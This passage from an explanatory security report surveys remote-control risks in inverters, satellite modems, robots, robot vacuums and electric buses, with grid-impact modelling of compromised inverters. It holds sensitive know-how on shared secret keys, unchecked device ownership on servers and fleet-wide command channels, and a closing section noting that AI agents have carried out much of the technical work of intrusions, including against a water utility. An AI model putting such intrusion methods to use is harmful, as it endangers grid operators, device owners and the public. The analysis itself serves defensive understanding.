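Deye told the German technology site heise online (*Photovoltaics*) that only "a few inverters", all in the United States, had displayed a message, and that it had not controlled or affected any device remotely. It said its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised for use and automatically show a warning if the check fails. Deye said this was meant to stop people using units that lacked US safety certification. Sol-Ark told heise that it had no control over Deye's actions and was not responsible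 for Deye-branded units. It nevertheless offered affected households what BornCity describes as a discount on replacement inverters.

Reports from owners conflict with Deye's description of a few warnings in one country. BornCity collected accounts of disabled inverters in Canada, Puerto Rico, Panama and Costa Rica. In one unverified account, a commenter with a house in Costa Rica reported 16 days without power or water before Deye supplied a code to unlock the inverter. In May 2025, Reuters cited three people who said inverters in the United States and elsewhere had been disabled from China, but it could not determine how many.

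In its denial, Deye did not explain where the inverter gets the result of the authorisation check. If the rule is in the firmware, Deye could have set it long before the shutdown, but if the inverter checks with a server, Deye could change the result at any time. BornCity understood Sol-Ark's statement to mean that inverters without an internet connection kept working, which would suggest that a server was involved. Either way, the manufacturer's software controlled whether households could use equipment they had bought, and no outsider had to break in.

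### The Viasat modems and German wind turbines

On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe that used a network owned by the American company Viasat. The following month, Viasat said that intruders had entered through poorly configured remote access, reached the part of the network used to manage customers' modems, and sent commands to many of them at once. The commands overwrote data the modems needed to connect. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne then identified a wiper they believed the attackers had used on the modems. In May 2022, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States blamed Russia for the attack.

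The German manufacturer Enercon monitored wind turbines over the satellite network and lost remote contact with about 5,800 of them, which had a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept running automatically, but Enercon could no longer diagnose or reset faulty ones remotely. The attack in Poland almost four years later also cut communication with renewable generators without stopping generation.

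Recovery was slow because some of the modems that had lost their connection could not be repaired over the network. By the end of March, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems to distributors. Enercon said in April that more than 95% of the affected turbines were back online.

This is the closest precedent for an attack on an inverter fleet. Intruders took over one company's command channel and used it to disable devices in several countries. The attack coincided with the invasion of Ukraine, whose military used the network, so the German turbines were probably not the target.

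### The CrowdStrike update

The largest of these failures was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on Windows computers, which then crashed and in many cases could not restart properly. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and the crashes also disrupted hospitals, banks and broadcasters.

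CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but somebody had to start many of the crashed ones in a special mode and delete the faulty file. About 97% of affected installations were working again within a week, according to the company. Technicians could reach most of these machines in offices, airports and data centres, which would not be true of rooftop inverters.

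The faulty file held a small set of data for detecting new threats. CrowdStrike sent such files to all customers at once so that protection would arrive quickly. Many customers had chosen to delay new versions of the main software as a precaution, but that setting did not cover these files. CrowdStrike's automated checks had also missed the error. The company later began releasing these updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to accept them.

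### How much of the feared chain has happened

| Case | Who held the channel | What reached the devices | Devices affected | Physical service | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Attackers, through the sites' own remote access | Corrupted firmware and destructive commands | At least 30 sites; no device count published | Generation continued without remote control | Time not published |
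| Second Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | Attackers, through a wind farm | Commands | Controllers at one plant | A turbine stopped; customers kept heat and power | Short outage; exact length not published |
| Deye inverters, 2024 | The manufacturer | Neither an update nor a command, according to Deye | "A few", according to Deye; no independent count | Some owners reported losing power | One owner reported 16 days |
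| Viasat modems, 2022 | Attackers, through the operator's management system | Commands | Tens of thousands of modems; 5,800 turbines lost contact | Internet access failed; turbines kept running | Weeks |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | The software company | A faulty update | 8.5 million computers | Flights, hospitals and other services suffered | Mostly within a week |

In the feared attack, an outsider takes over a manufacturer's channel to its inverters and sends a harmful update or command to much of the fleet. The inverters stop, the grid loses more power than it can replace, and repairs take so long that the shortage continues.

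The first two steps have happened to satellite modems, and the attackers in the Polish case put destructive firmware on energy equipment without access to any manufacturer's channel. Inverters have stopped working because of a decision by their manufacturer, although nobody has established how many. Attackers also caused blackouts in Ukraine in December 2015 and December 2016, which ESET attributes to Sandworm. Dragos notes that those attacks mainly hit distribution control centres and a transmission substation, which each serve a large area. Nobody is known to have cut power by disabling many small generators, which would be a different kind of attack.

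The claim with the least evidence is that disabling inverters would leave a grid unable to cope. In the Polish and German cases the generators kept running, and the reports about Deye concern individual homes. So far, researchers have only used grid models to study whether losing a large fleet would cause a blackout. Slow repair has already happened twice, and in both cases the devices could no longer receive a fix over the network.

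## How much harm could compromised inverters do to a power grid?

Someone who controlled many inverters at once could probably push voltages out of their safe range in parts of a grid, and in unfavourable conditions could force the grid to cut off some customers. Researchers have shown both effects in models. None of the main public studies shows inverters causing a national blackout that lasts for days. DNV modelled the European grid but keeps its detailed results confidential.

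### Frequency and inertia

Alternating current reverses direction many times a second, and all the conventional generators on a connected grid run at the same frequency. In Europe and Australia the normal frequency is 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 full cycles a second. It stays steady only while generators supply as much power as customers use. When a power station fails, the missing energy comes from the motion of the turbines at other stations, which slow down, and the frequency falls across the whole grid.

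Heavy machines slow down gradually, and engineers call this resistance to change inertia. Hui, Karumba and colleagues (2025), in *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters*, use a standard formula for how quickly frequency changes after a loss:

rate of change = (*f* / 2) × (Δ*P* / *K*)

Here *f* is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the missing power in megawatts and *K* is the energy stored in the spinning machines, in megawatt-seconds. Suppose a 50 Hz grid stores 100,000 megawatt-seconds and a 1,000-megawatt power station fails. The frequency starts to fall at 25 × 1,000 / 100,000, or 0.25 Hz per second. With half the stored energy, it would fall twice as fast. Solar panels and their inverters have no spinning parts, so replacing conventional stations with solar power reduces a grid's inertia.

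### Reserves and the 3,000-megawatt rule

Inertia gives reserves, mainly power stations and batteries on standby, time to raise their output when the frequency drops. If they cannot stop the fall, automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers to keep the rest of the grid running. This is called load shedding. In the Australian state that Hui and colleagues studied, it begins at 48.75 Hz and has five stages, each cutting 15% of demand.

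Operators size their reserves for a "reference incident", the largest sudden imbalance they expect the grid to withstand. EU rules set this at 3 gigawatts for continental Europe, whether the imbalance is a loss of generation or a surplus, according to the *Explanatory note for the FCR dimensioning rules proposal* (2018) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators. A 2025 document from the Italian energy regulator, ARERA, gives the same figure. Smaller grids plan for smaller losses. In Great Britain, *Part IV Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* bases the reference incident on the largest imbalance that a single event, such as the failure of one generator, may cause.

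The rule has worked in practice. According to SolarPower Europe, two French nuclear plants tripped at the same time in 2023 and Europe lost 2,660 megawatts, but the frequency fell only to about 49.88 Hz, well above the level that triggers load shedding. The 3,000-megawatt figure assumes that supply and demand are balanced beforehand, however. It is also a planning figure, and exceeding it wouldn't necessarily cause a blackout, because load shedding is still available if the reserves run out.

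### One inverter and many

Losing a 5-kilowatt household inverter would have no noticeable effect on a continental grid. Groom reported that the US Department of Energy, in its analysis of Chinese-made equipment, also concluded that one compromised inverter was unlikely to affect the whole grid.

Inverters can disrupt a grid when they all change output at once, which can happen without an attack. On 16 March 2021, a fast-moving bank of cloud crossed Western Australia and cut rooftop solar output by around 300 megawatts within a few minutes. The grid's frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, a drop that operators usually associate with the failure of a large generator. An instruction sent to a fleet of inverters could change output much faster than the clouds did, leaving reserves less time to respond.

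The Department of Energy also judged that coordinated manipulation across many sites could have larger effects but would be harder to carry out, according to pv magazine. Its analysis concerned undocumented radios, which an attacker would have to contact and coordinate inverter by inverter. A manufacturer's command channel already reaches the whole fleet, so an attacker would have less coordinating to do, and the main difficulty would be gaining control of the channel.

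### Voltage and the Iberian blackout

Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage varies by location, and operators have to keep it within limits at each one. High voltage wears out insulation, and low voltage makes many machines draw more current, which overheats motors, transformers and cables.

Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between generators and equipment such as motors and long cables without delivering net energy. Supplying reactive power somewhere raises the voltage there, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so a power station in another region may do little to correct a local voltage problem. Modern inverters can help keep voltage steady by supplying or absorbing reactive power, but a compromised inverter could disturb the voltage in the same way.

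Runaway voltage caused a blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Nearly 60 million people lost power, and the last of them got it back after about 17 hours, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, which did not include a cyberattack. Many renewable generators in Spain did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, some conventional generators did not control voltage effectively, and operators had to manually connect some of the equipment that lowers voltage. As the voltage rose, generators disconnected to protect themselves, which raised it further and caused more to disconnect. One inverter company reported that small units, such as household systems, disconnected too.

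Three groups of generators, of 355, 727 and 928 megawatts, tripped within about 20 seconds. The grid collapsed even though the total, 2,010 megawatts, was about two-thirds of the loss that continental Europe plans for, so a grid can fail even when it has enough reserves. Load shedding, which disconnects customers automatically, started but could not stop the collapse because it is designed for a shortage of power. Lightly loaded lines run at higher voltage, so disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further.

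Studies of inverter attacks, including *Grid Trouble in Paradise* and the paper by Hui and colleagues, have cited this blackout as an example of unstable frequency. But the investigators found that the frequency collapsed only after high voltage had caused many generators to disconnect. The lines between Spain and France then disconnected, and the rest of Europe had no disturbance, except for a small area of southern France that was briefly affected.

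### The Oahu model

*Grid Trouble in Paradise*, a study by researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, counted 66,379 solar devices and platforms on the public internet in more than 150 countries, nearly twice as many as Forescout had found. At least 11,826 appeared to have known vulnerabilities, judging by the software versions they displayed. The study did not test whether anyone could exploit these flaws, so some of the devices may be safe. About 64% of the devices in an initial count were still visible four months later. Enphase's total fell from 451 to 394 over that period, and the company confirmed that it had been working to reduce exposure.

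The researchers then estimated what the exposed inverters on the Hawaiian island of Oahu could do to its grid. They checked each inverter individually and kept only those with severe weaknesses, which account for 41.1 megawatts of generation. That is less than 4% of the 1,100-megawatt peak load in their model of the grid.

The model has 37 buses, which are points where power lines, generators and customers connect. An attacker who controlled all 41.1 megawatts could push the voltage at 18 of these buses below the grid's lower limit of 90% of normal. The worst-case voltages at those 18 buses are all below 80% of normal, and some are as low as 73%. At four buses, the voltage could rise slightly above the upper limit. Six of the 89 transmission lines could carry up to 12% more current than their rating allows. Operators might have to disconnect an overloaded line within minutes to protect it,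 which could cause outages.

These figures are an upper bound. The grid is synthetic, designed by other researchers to resemble Oahu's and checked for realism. The calculation assumes that an attacker controls all the inverters at once and knows exactly how the grid will respond. It also finds the worst case for each bus and line separately. The settings that do the most harm at one bus are generally not the worst for another, so the 18 worst-case voltage sags could not all occur at once, though the paper's summary can give the impression that they would.

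The model shows the grid only after it has settled into a new state, so it leaves out the first seconds of a disturbance. It also omits protective equipment, which might disconnect some customers and let the voltage recover, or disconnect so much that an outage spreads. Voltage drops this deep are surprising for such a small amount of compromised equipment, and a test on the utility's own model would show whether they depend on this particular network.

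The researchers repeated the calculation with smaller shares of the exposed inverters, in steps of ten percentage points. Some lines could be overloaded when the attacker controlled 30% of these inverters, and low voltage first appeared at 40%. Defenders could therefore reduce the possible harm by taking inverters off the public internet, even if some remained exposed.

### The Australian study

Hui and colleagues studied grid frequency, using a year of electricity market data from an Australian state where small solar systems sometimes supply about 75% of demand. Their introduction gives arguments for and against the claim that attacks on inverters could cause large outages. The argument against is that grids already withstand power station failures and cloudy weather, and run every night without solar power, so losing some inverters might not matter much.

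That argument holds for accidents but is weaker for deliberate attacks. Operators in the state set their reserves mainly to cover the failure of a conventional generator, and do not raise them in step with solar output. At times, reserves are small compared with the solar power on the grid and inertia is also low. In simulations of these periods, the sudden loss of a relatively small share of the state's rooftop solar triggered load shedding. A sudden surplus could force generators to disconnect.

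The researchers conclude that an attack would have a significant impact only if it were carefully planned, and they acknowledge several uncertainties. Customers' motors contribute some inertia that is hard to measure, and an error in that estimate could change the results considerably. Secretly coordinating many compromised inverters is difficult, and defenders might notice the preparations. Operators would disconnect the affected inverters once an attack began, so the attacker might not be able to repeat it. Linking reserves to solar output would make such attacks harder, though the researchers have not yet tested how well this would work.

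Earlier studies reached mixed results. According to Hui and colleagues, a 2020 study of New York City found that an attack through electric vehicle chargers was not feasible with the number of vehicles then on the road. They also argue that some estimates for Europe and South Australia may have been too high, because the studies behind them left out inertia and either treated reserves as fixed or ignored them.

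### How much capacity one vendor can reach

A few manufacturers supply most of the world's inverters. The Chinese companies Huawei and Sungrow accounted for 55% of global shipments in 2025, and nine of the ten largest suppliers were based in China, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in TaiyangNews' *US FCC Tightens Rules On Foreign Power Inverters*.

DNV's study for SolarPower Europe breaks down inverter shipments to Europe between 2015 and 2023 by brand. Of about 350 gigawatts, Huawei supplied 114, Sungrow 54, the German company SMA 30 and SolarEdge 25. DNV assumed that each manufacturer could control or update 70% of its inverters, and counted seven manufacturers with access to more than 10 gigawatts and 13 with more than 5. Applying the same 70% to the published brand figures gives six and 12, so DNV may have used more detailed data, but the small difference doesn't affect its argument.

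Press reports and lobby groups often say that 80% of Europe's inverters are Chinese, but the figure can refer to different things. The IEA estimates that China has around 80% of the world's inverter manufacturing capacity. The European Solar Manufacturing Council's *Presentation EU Business Roundtable on EU Inverter Financing* puts China's share of new inverter capacity in the EU in 2024 at about 80%. According to pv magazine's *EU security doctrine highlights high risk dependency on Chinese solar inverters* (2025), around 80% of the solar systems already in Europe rely on Chinese inverters. That last figure looks too high, because the Chinese brands that DNV lists add up to roughly 64% of shipments over the nine years. DW puts China's share of Europe's inverter imports in 2024 at 61%.

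About 65% of Europe's solar capacity is on roofs, where professional operators are rare. The Danish organisation SektorCERT considers small private systems especially vulnerable, according to Evertiq's *Solceller kan bli hackarnas väg in i elnätet* (2026).

### What DNV found for Europe

DNV also simulated manipulated inverters on the European grid, using models from ENTSO-E. Its main public finding is that an attacker who controlled 3 gigawatts of well-chosen inverters could cause "significant implications" for the grid. DNV considered the scenarios and detailed results too sensitive to publish, so outsiders cannot check how it reached that figure or what the implications would be. The figure matches the reference incident, but the rest of the public summary suggests that DNV's main concern is not a simple loss of generation.

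That summary describes the European grid as "quite resilient" to sudden losses of generation. DNV worries more about sudden changes in inverters' reactive power, which could swing the voltage so quickly that protective equipment disconnects other generators and substations. Grids can correct voltage, but DNV could not say how far or how quickly they would counteract such swings, and a full-scale experiment is not feasible.

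The European Solar Manufacturing Council, whose members compete with Chinese suppliers, stated this finding more strongly than DNV did. In a presentation, the council describes 3 gigawatts as the "minimum compromised capacity to destabilise the EU grid", and Huawei's 114 gigawatts as 38 times that threshold. In its public text, DNV does not call 3 gigawatts a minimum or claim that losing control of that much would always destabilise the grid. The council's comparison also counts everything Huawei shipped as still in service, online and running at full power.

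### Why the estimates differ

In the studies, 41.1 megawatts is enough to cause trouble on Oahu, compared with 3 gigawatts in Europe. Much of the difference comes from the size of the grids. Oahu's grid isn't connected to any other, while many countries share reserves across the continental European grid.

An attack could disturb a grid's frequency or its voltage. Frequency depends on the total power lost, so the Australian result depends on how much solar power disappears compared with reserves and inertia. Voltage depends more on where the inverters are and what equipment is nearby, so a small amount of generation in a weak part of a grid can disturb the local voltage without much effect on frequency. Hui and colleagues focused on frequency because they expect voltage attacks to cause mostly local instability. The Iberian blackout is a reason to be careful with that assumption, since a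 voltage problem there spread across two countries.

The results also differ because of assumptions about the attacker. The Oahu calculation assumes the attacker has perfect knowledge and control. The Australian simulations place attacks at moments when the grid is weak, and an attack at a random time would often do less harm. The Department of Energy's judgement, as reported, includes no model or number to compare with the others. The Oahu and Australian results are easier to assess than DNV's because the researchers published their methods, but neither study can show what would happen on the European grid.

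### From a local fault to a national blackout

A voltage problem, a regional outage and a long national blackout differ greatly in how many people they affect and how long the power is out.

| Outcome | What customers would notice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Local voltage problem | Flickering lights, faulty motors, some disconnections | *Grid Trouble in Paradise* models voltages outside safe limits; DNV describes similar concerns |
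| Regional outage | Part of a grid loses power, often through load shedding | Hui and colleagues simulate the start of load shedding; DNV warns of cascading disconnections |
| Prolonged national blackout | Most of a country has no power for days | None of these studies models one |

The Iberian blackout was national, but it was accidental and lasted less than a day. The IEA lists "lengthy blackouts" as a possible consequence of attacks on inverters but does not model how one would happen.

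If an attack permanently disabled a large fleet of inverters, the sudden loss could cause a blackout, but operators with enough other power stations could restart the grid without waiting for repairs. Grids already run without solar power every night. The lasting effects might be higher prices and less spare capacity, and a country that had closed many of its other power stations would have more difficulty. Disabling batteries would also reduce the supply after sunset, when grids increasingly use them.

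A blackout would be more likely to last if the disturbance also damaged large transformers or other equipment that takes a long time to replace. The Oahu researchers warn that low voltage can overheat transformers and motors, but they did not simulate this damage or how long repairs would take.

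## What security failures have been found in robots and connected vehicles?

Security researchers have taken full control of several robot models made by the Chinese company Unitree. In early 2026, a man who wanted to steer his robot vacuum with a game controller gained access to thousands of other people's vacuums. A Norwegian bus operator found that a manufacturer could in theory stop some of the operator's buses remotely. No one sent a harmful update to a fleet in any of these cases.

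A remote connection can leak data, let an outsider control the machine, or deliver altered software. Evidence of one of these failures is not evidence of the others. For example, a robot that sends its battery temperature to a remote server may still block commands from unauthorized users.

### The Unitree G1 assessment

The G1 is a walking humanoid robot that costs about $20,000 and weighs around 90 pounds (41 kilograms). Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, examined one for *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) by taking it apart, studying its stored programs and files, recording its network traffic and trying to break its encryption. He also ran an AI agent on it. He withheld the method he used to first get into the system.

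The robot connected to servers in China within five seconds of starting. Every 300 seconds it sent a report on its battery, orientation, joint positions and temperatures, running programs and memory use. Mayoral-Vilches found no notice to the operator, no request for consent and no way to opt out. He argues that this breaks European privacy law, though that depends partly on whether such reports count as personal data.

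It is less clear whether the robot also sent sound and pictures. The report's summary says that it did, but *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), a shorter companion paper, says that a limited inspection could not confirm it. The G1 could have done so, because it has microphones, a camera and software that can stream video to a cloud service.

The traffic figures give reason to doubt that the G1 was streaming video. During a ten-minute recording, the robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server, an average of about 2.5 kilobits per second. Live video typically needs at least a hundred times as much. The report also gives a steady rate of 1.03 megabits per second, but at that rate the robot would have sent about 77 megabytes in ten minutes. If the byte count is right, the G1 was not streaming video to that server during the recording, though it could have done so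 at another time or through another connection. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) cites the same research for "recurrent audio capture" sent to distant servers, but omits the caveat.

Mayoral-Vilches gave the G1's security a B+ and called its design probably the most elaborate he had seen in a commercial robot. The G1 changes its internal password at every start, and part of its encryption, which he could not fully break, depends on the individual robot's hardware. In his comparison with the rest of the industry, he credited the G1 with having no hardcoded secrets, although he had found one.

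### Why a shared secret affects every robot

The secret was an encryption key that protects the G1's configuration files and is the same in every G1. Mayoral-Vilches and his co-authors confirmed this on several units. They also describe a second key, shared by several Unitree models, that protects the Bluetooth connection owners use to set up their robots. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) reports independently that every four-legged Go2 robot and every copy of its control app contain the same key.

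All devices can safely share the public key that checks signatures, but sharing a secret key is unsafe because anyone who reads it can do whatever its rightful holders can do.

If a manufacturer uses the same secret key in all 10,000 of its robots, someone who buys one and extracts the key has the key to every other robot, including those in hospitals or police stations that the buyer could never have taken apart. The manufacturer then has to change the key on all 10,000, and any robot that stays offline keeps the old one. If each robot had its own key, the buyer would learn nothing useful about the other 9,999.

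An attacker who knew the shared setup key would still have to get near each robot, because Bluetooth works over short distances. The G1's configuration key is an even milder problem, since the hardware-dependent layer still protected the files from complete decryption.

### Other flaws in Unitree robots

On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of four Unitree robots, the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the flaw gave anyone in Bluetooth range complete control of the robot. The researchers' published demonstration only restarts the robot, but they warned that an infected robot could infect others nearby without further human involvement. All four models were affected because they share firmware, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*,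 an entry in the US government's public catalogue of security flaws.

In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more routes to full control of the G1, one of which starts over Bluetooth. He said an intruder could switch off collision detection and other safety checks. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) notes that Laflamme tested robot-to-robot spread with two units in the same room, so nobody knows how far an infection would travel in a warehouse or on a campus.

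Some flaws could be exploited from any distance. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, presented at a conference in Hamburg in December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao described a fault in Unitree's cloud service that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet, including its camera and speaker. They also controlled a G1 by radio in a recorded demonstration. In another, a G1 running software they had modified punched a test dummy when it heard a codeword, according to heise online's *39C3*. They had modified the software on a robot in their possession and did not deliver it through Unitree's update channel.

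An outsider could alter a Unitree firmware update and the robot would still accept it as genuine, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026). Code signing should prevent this. The entry says the problem appeared to affect everything the company sold as of 26 February 2026, but that there was no publicly documented way to get altered firmware onto a robot without its owner's knowledge.

An older case resembles the dispute over hidden radios in inverters. In 2025, researchers reported that Unitree's Go1 quadruped contained a remote-access service that owners had not been told about. They could not say whether Unitree had built it to spy on users or whether it was "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming", as Makris told Axios in *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). The chair of the US House committee on China called it a direct national security threat. In a statement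 published in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree called it a vulnerability and blamed hackers who, it said, had illegally obtained the management key for an outside company's connection service. The Go1 case is better documented than the inverter reports, because all sides agree on the maker, the model and the existence of the service, and dispute only why it was there.

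### Unitree's response

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree about the Bluetooth flaw in May 2025. They say they went public because the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. It told the researchers who had controlled a G1 by radio that only the next generation of hardware would solve that problem. Those researchers say the company did not start building a security team until 2025.

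Unitree handled the 2026 report much better. Any account holder had been able to use the company's cloud service to unlock any G1, because the service didn't check who owned the robot. Unitree fixed the flaw about two months after Laflamme reported it and paid him $5,000. He described the cooperation as close to ideal.

The flaws in Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid robot had not been fully fixed when they became public. As of 28 August 2026, The Hacker News had found no confirmed firmware release that fixed them in the robot itself (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists versions up to 1.5.2 as affected by the Bluetooth flaw. SC Media (2026) reports that it is unconfirmed whether other Unitree models have the same flaws.

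Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree's robots because they are affordable and easy to get, so the long list of known flaws does not prove that these robots are the least secure. A robot that costs ten times as much, or that only armies can buy, may have just as many flaws that nobody outside its manufacturer has looked for.

### How security differs between makers

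Sabouri's survey draws on 130 publications and compares six makes of quadruped. Spot, made by the American company Boston Dynamics, ranks best for security in that comparison. Every Spot has its own encryption keys, so a key extracted from one would not unlock the others. The robot and its operator's device also verify each other's identity, and the robot checks signatures on its firmware.

The American company Ghost Robotics scored far lower. Military forces in the United States and allied countries use its Vision 60 robot for patrols and reconnaissance. In October 2025, Spain's cybersecurity agency published three flaws in it. The worst, rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity, would let someone on the robot's network pose as the operator and give the robot any command. Xiaomi's CyberDog came with a publicly known default password. Sabouri found no published flaws in ANYmal, a Swiss robot that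 inspects oil, gas and mining sites, but also found no independent security audit and no public description of how it protects its connections. ANYmal is certified for use in explosive atmospheres, but those certificates concern physical safety.

Sabouri scores each robot from 0 to 10 in five areas. Unitree and Ghost Robotics both average 2.2, but Ghost falls to 1.4 when the weighting favours safety, because of its missing login checks. The scores are only a rough guide because they rely on public information and subtract points for each known flaw, which penalises the robots that researchers have studied most. Robots with little documentation also get cautious scores that may underrate them.

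Cheaper consumer robots have had similar problems. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a separate study with the same main title as the G1 paper, found that a window-cleaning robot from HOBOT downloads firmware over an unencrypted connection, so someone could replace the firmware in transit. It also found working credentials for the systems of Hypershell, which makes powered exoskeletons, and confirmed that they gave access to a support mailbox with about 3,300 emails. The study also lists a possible fault in the exoskeleton's motor settings, but without a working demonstration.

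### The DJI vacuums

In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to drive his DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller, so he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. The servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*).

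The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* is the better source on what Azdoufal could do, because its reporter watched him do it. In nine minutes, his laptop listed 6,700 devices and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. He had access to over 10,000 devices, counting DJI's portable power stations, which use the same servers. Using only the serial number of a vacuum owned by the reporter's colleague, he retrieved its battery level and an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

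The reporter did not see Azdoufal drive a stranger's vacuum or look through its camera. DJI had blocked those functions by the day of the demonstration, though Azdoufal could still view live video from his own vacuum without entering its PIN. He said he had earlier tested remote control and video with a friend. DJI acknowledged that the flaw could in theory have given outsiders live video. The exposure of data from thousands of homes is therefore well established, while the evidence for remote control is Azdoufal's account and DJI's partial confirmation.

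DJI said it had found the problem itself in late January and fixed it with updates on 8 and 10 February. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found the flaw first. DJI also told The Verge that the problem was solved, but about half an hour later the reporter saw thousands of devices respond. The company later explained that the first fix had not reached all its servers. After investigating, DJI attributed nearly all the activity to researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI says it found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data, and that the Romo already held several security certifications.

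The vacuums' messages were encrypted on their way to the servers, but the servers did not check which customer was entitled to which device. Laflamme found the same kind of omission at Unitree a few months later. Such a mistake exposes every connected machine at once, but the vendor can fix it quickly on its own servers. By contrast, the owner of a G1 with a faulty radio has to wait for new hardware.

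In 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums, chased pets with them and shouted racist slurs through their speakers, according to The Verge.

### Ruter's bus test

In August 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, had experts examine two electric buses inside a mountain, cut off from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch company VDL.

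In *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, Ruter says that the manufacturer, Yutong, had direct digital access to each bus for software updates and diagnostics. Yutong could reach the battery and power supply controls through a mobile connection, so "in theory" it could stop a bus or make it unusable. The buses' cameras had no internet connection and could not send pictures out. Experts also found flaws in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use, and its provider has fixed them.

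Ruter's test established that a path existed from the manufacturer to systems the bus needs to move, but Ruter does not describe anyone stopping a bus remotely or installing a harmful update. Reports of the test were often less careful. Fortune (2025) wrote that it had shown the buses' manufacturer "could remotely turn them off", and RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute, wrote that Yutong could disable the buses "at will".

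Yutong told the Guardian that it "strictly complies" with the laws of the countries where its vehicles operate, according to Telegrafi's *'Alarm' in Norway as Chinese-made buses can reportedly be stopped remotely*. Particle News, which puts the number of Yutong buses in Norway at about 850, says the company also disputes that it can steer them remotely. Ruter had not claimed that it could. Yutong's promise to obey the law does not change the technical finding, because someone who breaks into its systems could still misuse its access to the buses.

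The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air, and Ruter took little further interest in it. This reflects the bus's age more than a difference between Dutch and Chinese manufacturers. Newer buses from other companies, including a Mercedes model, also receive remote updates, according to Briefly's *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests*. Ruter's findings prompted investigations in Denmark and Britain.

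Ruter was not very worried about its own fleet. The Yutong bus has few links between its systems and only one outside connection, so the operator can isolate the bus or delay updates to inspect them first. Ruter expects this to become harder as buses gain driver-assistance and self-driving functions.

### What each case demonstrated

| Case | Data collection | Remote control | Malicious update |
|---|---|---|---|
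| G1 assessment, 2025 | Shown for machine status; not confirmed for sound or video | Not the main subject; other work showed it | Not shown |
| Unitree Bluetooth flaws, 2025 and 2026 | Possible after a takeover | Full control shown at close range | Not shown |
| Unitree cloud flaw, 2025 | Camera access shown | Takeover over the internet shown | Not shown |
| Unitree update flaw, 2026 | Not relevant | Not relevant | Robots trust altered firmware; no known way to deliver it secretly |
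| DJI vacuums, 2026 | Shown for thousands of devices | Reported by the finder; not seen by the press on other people's devices | Not shown |
| Yutong buses, 2025 | Cameras offline | Stopping a bus possible in theory | Access for updates confirmed; no harmful update tried |

### How robots and vehicles differ from inverters

A compromised robot can hurt somebody on its own, whereas a single compromised inverter has almost no effect on a grid. Sabouri calculates that a 50-kilogram quadruped moving at 3 metres per second has 225 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a 15-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres. Robots of this kind often work among people, while inverters are fixed in place, usually on a wall or in a field.

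There are also fewer robots than inverters. Unitree had sold over 50,000 G1s, according to the researchers in Hamburg rather than the company, while Enphase's update on Oahu alone reached about 800,000 microinverters. Robots also aren't linked by anything like the grid. If intruders took over a thousand robots in a thousand buildings, the harm would be roughly that of a thousand separate incidents, whereas a thousand megawatts of inverters switching off together can trip generators that nobody attacked. Buses fall in between, because stopping a city's fleet would disrupt many more people than the passengers on board.

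An off switch is also more useful on some devices than on others. The owner of a misbehaving vacuum can pick it up. Cutting the power to a walking robot is riskier. A quadruped balances by constant adjustment, so an emergency stop in mid-stride can make it fall on someone beside it, though once stopped it can do no further harm. Switching off an inverter by hand protects the house it serves, but if the attacker wants to take power away from the grid, each owner who switches one off adds to the loss.

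## What could a compromised AI agent add to these risks?

AI agents can now do most of the technical work of breaking into a poorly defended company network, and one has completed a simulated attack on industrial controls. An intruder has used AI agents against a real water utility, but attempts to log in to its industrial systems failed. No public case connects a compromised autonomous agent to a physical attack on a fleet of devices. So far, agents have mainly reduced the skill and labour needed for familiar kinds of attack.

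### The 2025 espionage campaign

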